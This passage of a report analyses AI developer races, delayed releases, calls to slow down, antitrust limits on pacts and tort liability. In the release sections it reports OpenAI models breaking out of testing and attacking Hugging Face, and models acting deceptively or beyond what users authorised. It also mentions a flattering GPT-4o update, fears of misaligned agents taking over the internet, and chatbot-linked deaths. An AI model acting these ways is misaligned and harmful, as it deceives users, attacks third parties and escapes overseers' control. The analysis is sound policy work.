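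In Gan's race, adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two developers to 81 percent with four or five. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent would lower the chance only from 75 percent to about 54 percent, because developers would respond by moving compute from serving customers to capability research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) examines companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also raises the risk depends on the size of the market. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. They might do this because dropping out would leave them exposed to a disaster caused by a rival, with no chance of winning.

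### When firms wait for each other

In the two-firm example, each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, but in other models a firm would prefer to stop if its rival did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that face a danger determined by the most advanced technology either has built. If one stops and the other continues, the danger remains and the firm that stopped loses business. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too.

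If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses business in the meantime, and both may keep racing until there is a disaster. The same may happen if each suspects that the other will never stop.

Faster monitoring can help, because when one firm stops, the other can respond sooner. But it also gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, and that an early stop becomes possible again only once detection is fast enough.

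Competition can also make firms release too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it privately first. The firm that releases first wins more of the market, but its rival then learns whether a similar product is safe without taking the risk itself. When private tests reveal little and the two products are alike, each firm may prefer to let the other go first, even when they would earn more in total if both released now.

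How dangerous the product seems partly determines which effect is stronger. As the chance that it is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated. Firms are therefore most likely to rush when a disaster looks unlikely, as rare catastrophes usually do beforehand.

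Choi and colleagues also argue that full liability can be excessive, because a firm that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit will release too late. If customers gain $3 for every $1 the firm earns, a firm with no competitors would choose the right date if it paid for a quarter of the harm. With a competitor, it might still release too early at that level, because being first wins customers. The right amount of liability therefore depends on how much customers gain from an early release and how much a firm gains by releasing before its rival.

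### Safety that customers notice

Competition for customers can also improve safety. Trout gives the example of chatbots that make up facts, which discourages banks and other cautious businesses from using AI for important work. A developer that eliminated these errors would win a lot of business, so developers spend heavily on the problem without any need for a lawsuit.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of competition. Several firms, such as travel agencies, use one developer's model to serve customers. When the model gives bad advice, the firm using it bears the cost. A firm that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes lowers its costs and can take business from the others. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their combined profit.

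Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), a small cut in one firm's costs raises its own profit by about 3.7 times as much as it raises the profit of the whole group, so its rivals lose most of what it gains. A firm also took its rival's customers in the two-firm example, but it did so by rushing, whereas here it does so by being safer.

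Even in this model, competition does not always raise total spending on safety, because it also lowers the agencies' profits and so gives them less reason to invest. The developer may spend too little as well. A safer AI model benefits all the agencies, but the developer negotiates its fee with each one separately and recovers only part of what they save. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more for a safer AI model, but they can't do so when each negotiates separately.

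Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and Trout argues that competition does little to prevent them. Work on a rare danger gives a developer no reliable advantage over its rivals. Most customers would not pay much to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyberattack on strangers, even if they could tell that a developer had done it. The work also takes engineers away from features that customers would notice this month.

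As evidence that safety research is neglected, Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give it more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the overall share did not change, but fewer researchers chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that the neglected research is the work on catastrophic risks. The survey is weak evidence because it recorded what researchers wanted, not what companies spent.

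Pollution is a more direct test, because most of its victims are not customers. One study that Trout cites found that companies in industries with fewer competitors did more to control pollution, but later work contradicted it. The theory that competition leads companies to neglect outsiders is plausible, but the evidence from other industries does not show that it happens everywhere.

### Research that rivals can copy

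Developers may also spend too little on safety research because their rivals can use the results. Suppose a research project costs 10 and would save each of two firms 6 in expected losses. The project is worth doing because it saves 12 in total. But a firm that pays for it alone loses 4 while its rival saves 6, so each would rather wait for the other to pay.

AI research is easy to copy because its result is usually an idea or an algorithm. Trout notes that economists have found that such knowledge spreads between companies more easily than other assets do. A rival may be able to copy a training method, but not a data centre, by reading about it.

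Having more firms in the market can also lower spending on research, because a project costs the same however many customers a firm has, and a smaller firm gains less from it. If four firms shared the market in this example, each would save only 3, so none would pay 10 for the project, even if it could keep the results secret.

These problems affect some research more than others. Developers have put a lot of work into training models on people's ratings of their answers, because this makes the product better and each small improvement benefits them quickly. Trout expects them to underfund work that is more exploratory, such as designing AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Such work might take years to produce anything useful, and by then everyone might know how to do it.

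Once the research exists, though, copying is good for safety because every developer can use the results. If developers could keep their discoveries secret, they would have more reason to pay for research, but everyone else's models would be more dangerous. The firms in the example could avoid this trade-off by each paying 5 for a joint project, if they trusted each other enough to share the results and competition law allowed it.

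In Gan's model, if every developer published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and withhold a good deal, so much of the reason to race would remain. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals would get the discoveries.

### A reputation that all developers share

An accident at one developer could make customers and governments distrust all of them. Suppose ten developers of equal size would together lose $100 billion in sales after a disaster. The one that caused it would lose only $10 billion, and its competitors would lose the rest. Each developer therefore has less reason to prevent the disaster than a single company that would bear the whole loss.

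Trout compares this with nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, public opposition and new regulation hurt the whole American industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. American plant owners realised that they depended on one another's conduct. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

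The owners also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, shares good practice and grades each operator. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. It succeeded partly because the federal regulator could take away an operator's licence if pressure from other companies failed.

From 1975, American law made reactor owners share the cost of very large accidents at one another's plants, which gave them a financial reason to watch each other. But they did not set up an effective body to do so until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still far from being able to play the same role.

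Good intentions would not solve the problem either. Suppose five developers each want only what is best for the world, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The threat of damages does little to deter a developer that is mistakenly sure its model is safe, because it does not expect to pay them.

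## What release decisions and attempts to slow down show

If competition makes developers less careful, they will sometimes cut safety tests short to meet a release date and will seldom hold back a model that is ready to sell. Fairly good evidence supports the first prediction, most of it about OpenAI. The second has held up less well, because both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed major models in 2026. Neither lost its place at the front of the industry as a result.

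### Tests run to a deadline

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to release the model in May as planned. Unnamed sources told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

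The Financial Times reported a similar pattern at OpenAI in April 2025. Eight people familiar with the company's testing said that testers now had days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may well be true, and if so, the number of days is a poor measure of how careful the testing is. But automation may not help find faults that people notice only after working with a model for weeks.

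In May 2025, CNBC gave the example of Google, which had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and safety tests. Google published the card weeks after the release. Anyone can check those dates, but they don't show whether Google did the tests late or only the card.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. The New York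 Times saw the messages but did not name the employees, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether better monitoring would have prevented the breakout.

In this case, unlike the earlier ones, the deadline affected how securely OpenAI ran its tests, and the harm came before release. Withholding a model from customers does not prevent that kind of accident.

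Most of these stories concern OpenAI, possibly as much because its staff talk to journalists more as because it tests the least. Silence from staff elsewhere is weak evidence that other developers test more.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". In that case, the framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly that it is lowering them, and keep them more protective than the rival's.

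The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 had a similar clause. It said that if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

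The reasoning behind such clauses is sound when each company is considered alone. Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack is 1 percent, and a careless rival's model raises it to 5 percent. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so they would gain little from a second one. If OpenAI then weakened its own safeguards, the chance might rise only to 5.2 percent, but if the rival had been careful, the same decision would have raised it from 1 to 5 percent.

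But every developer can reason this way, so one careless release can loosen safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but the minimum standard then depends on the least careful company. A developer also has to judge for itself, while it is losing customers, whether the extra risk is small.

### Models that developers held back

| Model | What the developer did | What a rival did meanwhile |
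| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic moved general access from February to June 2026 | Meta released a weaker model in April |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed the release in August 2026, then began it on 3 September | No clear gain by a rival |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release | Anthropic released new models on 9 November |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027 | Too early to tell |

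Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this explanation in *Claude Mythos*, because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many of the bugs and was working with large technology and security companies, so a false explanation would soon have been exposed.

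Others suspected more ordinary motives. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether calling a model dangerous has become a way to advertise its power, and whether Anthropic cited the danger to hide a shortage of computing capacity. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* describes the shortage as a likely factor in the decision. Anthropic's Claude website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73 percent availability), and the company had just stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside tools.

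These explanations are compatible, and a shortage of computing capacity would have made the delay less costly, since the machines could run older models instead. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although Mythos was restricted for most of that quarter. The restriction did not keep customers away, though revenue might have grown faster with a general release.

By delaying, Anthropic mostly gave up part of its lead. Amodei wrote in October, in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't check how long the lead was, but it was probably large in April. Mythos solved 77.8 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding programming test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 57.7 percent. Meta's Muse Spark, released a day after the Mythos announcement,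 ranked slightly below Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 on a combined index, according to R&D World. The delay fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more care when the runner-up is far behind.

OpenAI's first delay was shorter. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capabilities had by then been confirmed as critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

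OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In a few weeks, OpenAI was able to add safeguards but evidently not to remove that tendency. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, which may help explain why it didn't delay the release further.

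The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is better documented, because OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained it on the record to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises Jain as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Mint also reports one improvement, that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to choose between restraint and the persistence that customers want from an agent.

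Waiting was only partly a sacrifice for OpenAI. It had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety one, because businesses don't want an agent that misreports what it has done. OpenAI also recovered quickly, releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the meantime, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so OpenAI's customers had alternatives, but no published figure shows how many switched.

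Anthropic's latest delay comes earlier, at pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his argument that six weeks is substantial when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continued during the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

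The blog Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows what the original schedule was. It also notes that the October S-1 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. The disclosure is some reason to believe the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. But it doesn't show that Anthropic delayed as long as safety required.

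Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution. But there was no sign of the punishment that the theory predicts. One reason may be that delaying pretraining leaves current products on sale and frees machines to run them. Any loss of revenue would come months later, when the next model arrived late.

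Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report relies on insiders' accounts, so the size of each group is unknown. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would reduce sales but not slow development, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

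### When an early release is better

Delaying a release can also harm people. If a model would speed up medical research or help companies repair their software, people go without those benefits for each month it is withheld. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Developers can also overestimate the danger. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and Mowshowitz calls that model harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time.

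Real use also reveals faults that tests miss, partly because it involves far more conversations. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of a million. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. After release, ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases on the first day. Users also try things that testers might not think of.

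In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later wrote that its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

The argument works when each failure is small and the developer can undo the release. If the one faulty conversation in a million helps somebody cause a catastrophe, even one case is too many. A limited release is a compromise, because ten thousand trusted users who each hold 100 conversations would have a 63 percent chance of encountering the fault and would include fewer criminals than the general public. Both Mythos and GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, giving those organisations time to fix their systems. But OpenAI's limited stage was due to last only days, and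 repairs to widely used software can take much longer.

### Calls to slow down together

A developer that wants more time can slow down alone and risk losing its lead, or persuade the others to slow down too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

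The statement does not yet include a call to slow down, and its signatories disagree about whether anyone should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks it is better to plan in advance than to panic.

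According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had taken the position in June that it would support a pause if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. Such a promise commits a developer to little, because it no longer applies if any of the others refuses to stop.

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked for less than a pause, and sooner. He gave two reasons. AI was helping to build its own successors, so progress was accelerating, and the July incident had shown that developers did not fully control their systems. He feared that in six to twelve months, a similar group of misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

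1. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would get access like that of employees, so that they could check whether a developer keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

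The first step makes the other two more credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company is more willing to stop if its rival will quickly see that it has stopped. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary standards will work better with evaluators permanently in place to verify them.

The second step can't provide as much time as Amodei wants. He writes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he says that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, which is rarely more than six to twelve months by his estimate. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, or from measures that hold China back, such as limits on chip exports.

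The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports a ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared tests before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broad limit on the pace of development would be the hardest.

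The other chief executives replied within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators and said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk announced no policy. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

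Critics distrusted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares. A leading company gains from rules that keep its rivals behind it. That is a reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the proposed pace is wrong. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they refused, the proposal was probably an attempt to capture the regulators.

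Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China down. Each government therefore had reason to suspect that slowing down would help the other.

### What has happened since September

On 29 September, Trump signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but nobody can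 enforce the accord in court, and it sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent on the same day.

Embedded evaluation has made the most progress. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organisations, each with a defined scope. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this good but less than the full access both companies had promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

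One early result was METR's November estimate, based on internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, but his company was still accelerating. Outsiders would have had little way of knowing this without METR's access.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) moves from voluntary steps to legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let regulators block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Obeying these rules would not protect a careless company from lawsuits.

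In the meantime, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety research during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research. The line between safety and capability research is hard to draw even in good faith, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

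Hours after the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. A waiting period limits speed rather than capability, so the two leading developers did not yet agree on what to limit. On the third step, Amodei credits the White House with moving towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful in a crisis but would not slow any developer down.

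### Why a pact could be illegal

Even if developers agreed on a limit, antitrust law might prevent them from signing it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But price fixing and agreements between competitors solely to limit output are among the kinds that are automatically illegal, whatever the motive. A court could well treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly the same way.

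If two developers agree not to release new models before March, customers go without better products for three months, while both companies keep selling the old ones without fear of losing business. In the earlier two-firm example, such a pact would protect outsiders and raise both firms' earnings. A court would have trouble telling it from an ordinary cartel.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, a society of engineers argued that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Informal approval from the White House would not be much protection either. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had coordinated to raise prices argued that government officials knew about it, and lost.

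The existing safe harbour, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers joint research and some joint production. Courts must weigh the benefits of such a venture rather than condemn it automatically. If the partners notify the government in time, a successful claimant can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Two developers could probably use the act to share the cost of research into making models more honest.

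The act does not generally protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, as a pacing pact would. It covers organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight therefore describes the act's protection as partial, and suggests that developers involve the government or seek a new exemption. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, is legally much safer than a promise to slow down together.

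Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would then set the rules for everyone else. A law that made every developer wait 60 to 90 days would avoid both the antitrust problem and Gomez's objection, because each company would be obeying Congress rather than its competitors. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

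## Which harms the law makes developers pay for

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays when an AI model causes harm, so US courts rely mostly on tort law, which includes negligence and strict liability. Judges developed most tort rules case by case, and the rules differ from state to state. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that developers already face considerable liability, particularly if they neglect safety practices that are common in the industry. They also find that courts could differ on many of the new questions AI raises.

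The rules work best for a person who has a physical injury and a clear record of what the model did. Many losses that AI could cause involve no physical injury or leave no such record.

### What the baker has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the baker in the earlier example has to prove duty, carelessness and causation, and that she suffered a kind of damage the law compensates. She has to convince the jury that her account of each disputed fact is more likely than not.

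The baker should have little trouble showing that the developer owed her a duty. Lawfare explains that the general duty protects people's bodies and property, while duties to prevent other injuries, such as emotional harm, are more limited. But suppose the police close the street for a month, and a café opposite loses $40,000 in sales. Under the rule most US courts follow, the café can't recover its lost income from the developer because it has no physical damage. (The baker can, because her lost income follows from the damage to her shop.) In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. Judges fear that without this limit, one accident could lead to endless claims.

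The limit matters more for software than for boilers. If an AI coding agent's mistake took a payment network offline for a day, shops could lose billions of dollars without anything physical breaking. The network would have a contract with the developer, but the shops might have no claim against the developer.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes a related gap, using the example of a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then cheats a customer out of money. If a human salesman had done this, the customer could sue him for fraud, and usually his employer too. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit fraud in the legal sense. Nobody has to pay, because the developer also had no duty to protect the customer from a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take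 care not to release agents whose conduct would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

Carelessness is harder for the baker to prove than duty. The developer has the test results and internal emails, and the baker will probably need expert witnesses to explain them. Ramakrishnan thinks that a victim of really bad behaviour by a model will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but may settle for less or not sue because of the expense. He proposes that a clear malfunction, such as ignoring a pressure alarm, should be enough by itself to reach a jury.

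Juries also compare a company with its competitors. According to the RAND primer, courts will usually treat leaving out a precaution that most developers take as strong evidence of negligence. A careful developer can therefore raise the standard for everyone by publishing its methods. But if competition leads every developer to shorten its tests, a plaintiff has no better example to point to. Courts don't have to accept an industry's own standard, though. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most owners didn't yet supply them.

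Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. If its researchers report that the model sometimes ignores alarms, a plaintiff's lawyer can use the report to show that the company knew about the problem. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw, because society depends on developers to discover most of the dangers, and it is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation as well as lawsuits.

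### Several companies, and sometimes a criminal

A jury can divide the blame among the developer that trained the model, the heating company that built the controller, and the landlord, who may have skipped an inspection. In the Tesla Autopilot case, the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and 67 percent on the driver, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The rest of what Tesla owed was punitive damages.

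If the jury puts 30 percent of the blame for the boiler on the developer, the developer's share of the baker's $8 million is $2.4 million. In some states the developer pays only that, and the baker bears the rest if the heating company is bankrupt. In others she can collect the full $8 million from the developer. In California she could collect all her medical bills and lost income from either company, but each would owe only its own share of the compensation for pain.

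A developer may argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did. That isn't necessarily a defence, since courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A boiler explosion, for example, is a foreseeable type of harm. The defence is stronger when an AI agent does something quite unlike its task. The European think tank interface notes that it may be difficult to hold anyone responsible when neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it.

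A developer may also be liable when a criminal misuses its model. The RAND primer finds that most American courts will hold a company liable for carelessly enabling a crime that it could reasonably have foreseen. Developers publish long reports on how criminals might misuse their models, which makes it hard for them to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse. But most of the misuse in those reports has never happened on a large scale, and some courts may require a more specific warning. Others may refuse to hold the developer liable even for foreseeable misuse, an issue on which state courts already disagree in cases about guns.

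### Whether an AI model is a product

The baker could also sue under product liability law, which Brookings describes as covering injuries and property damage from defective products. She would have to show that a defect in the product caused her injury, but she might not have to show that anyone was careless. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a controller that ignores alarms fails that test. Many instead ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. To prove that, she would need much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

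This route is open only if the model counts as a product and not a service. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Even if courts decide that it is, product liability generally covers things that a company has sold or distributed. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a victim would probably have had to rely on other claims.

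Some scholars would avoid the problem by applying to AI the strict liability that courts use for explosives. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues for this because present law holds developers liable only when negligence can be proved. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, because strict liability for every misuse would discourage developers from offering powerful models whose benefits go largely to other people. Choi and colleagues' model supports his concern about benefits, but it doesn't address the risk that a developer could be careless in a way no outsider can prove, which is most worrying for a new kind of disaster.

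### Deaths linked to chatbots

The table lists the main cases and the latest reported step in each.

| Case | Main claim | Amount | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Copying of pirated books | $1.5 billion | Settled in 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Death of a 14-year-old user | Undisclosed | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Death of a 16-year-old user | Unspecified | OpenAI denies responsibility |
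| First County Bank v. OpenAI | Killing of a user's mother | Unspecified | Court combined it with about a dozen others |
| Florida State University shooting suits | Deaths and injuries in a 2025 attack | Unspecified | OpenAI sought dismissal again in November 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability | "Potentially billions", says the state | State requested an injunction in September 2026 |
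| Wolf River Electric v. Google | False statements in search results | At least $110 million | Google moved it to federal court in June 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | False statements by AI | At least $15 million | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | None (seeks an injunction) | Filed in September 2026 |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Dangerous AI development | None (seeks an injunction) | Filed in November 2026 |

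Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and four similar ones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The settlement left no appeals ruling for other judges to follow, and its terms are secret, so other developers can't use it to estimate what such a case costs.

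The parties in Raine dispute causation. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI replied that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the chatbot caused or contributed to the harm. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's suicide, so his parents have to persuade the court that ChatGPT contributed enough to his death for OpenAI to be liable.

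Similar claims continue. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* covers the death of a 40-year-old man in Colorado, and LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) covers the death of a boy who had been discussing philosophy with the chatbot.

The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, have an unusually detailed record to support their allegation that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping the medicine that controlled her seizures. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she raised concerns about it in the chats at least 158 times, and a test after her death found little of the drug in her blood. OpenAI says that the model involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

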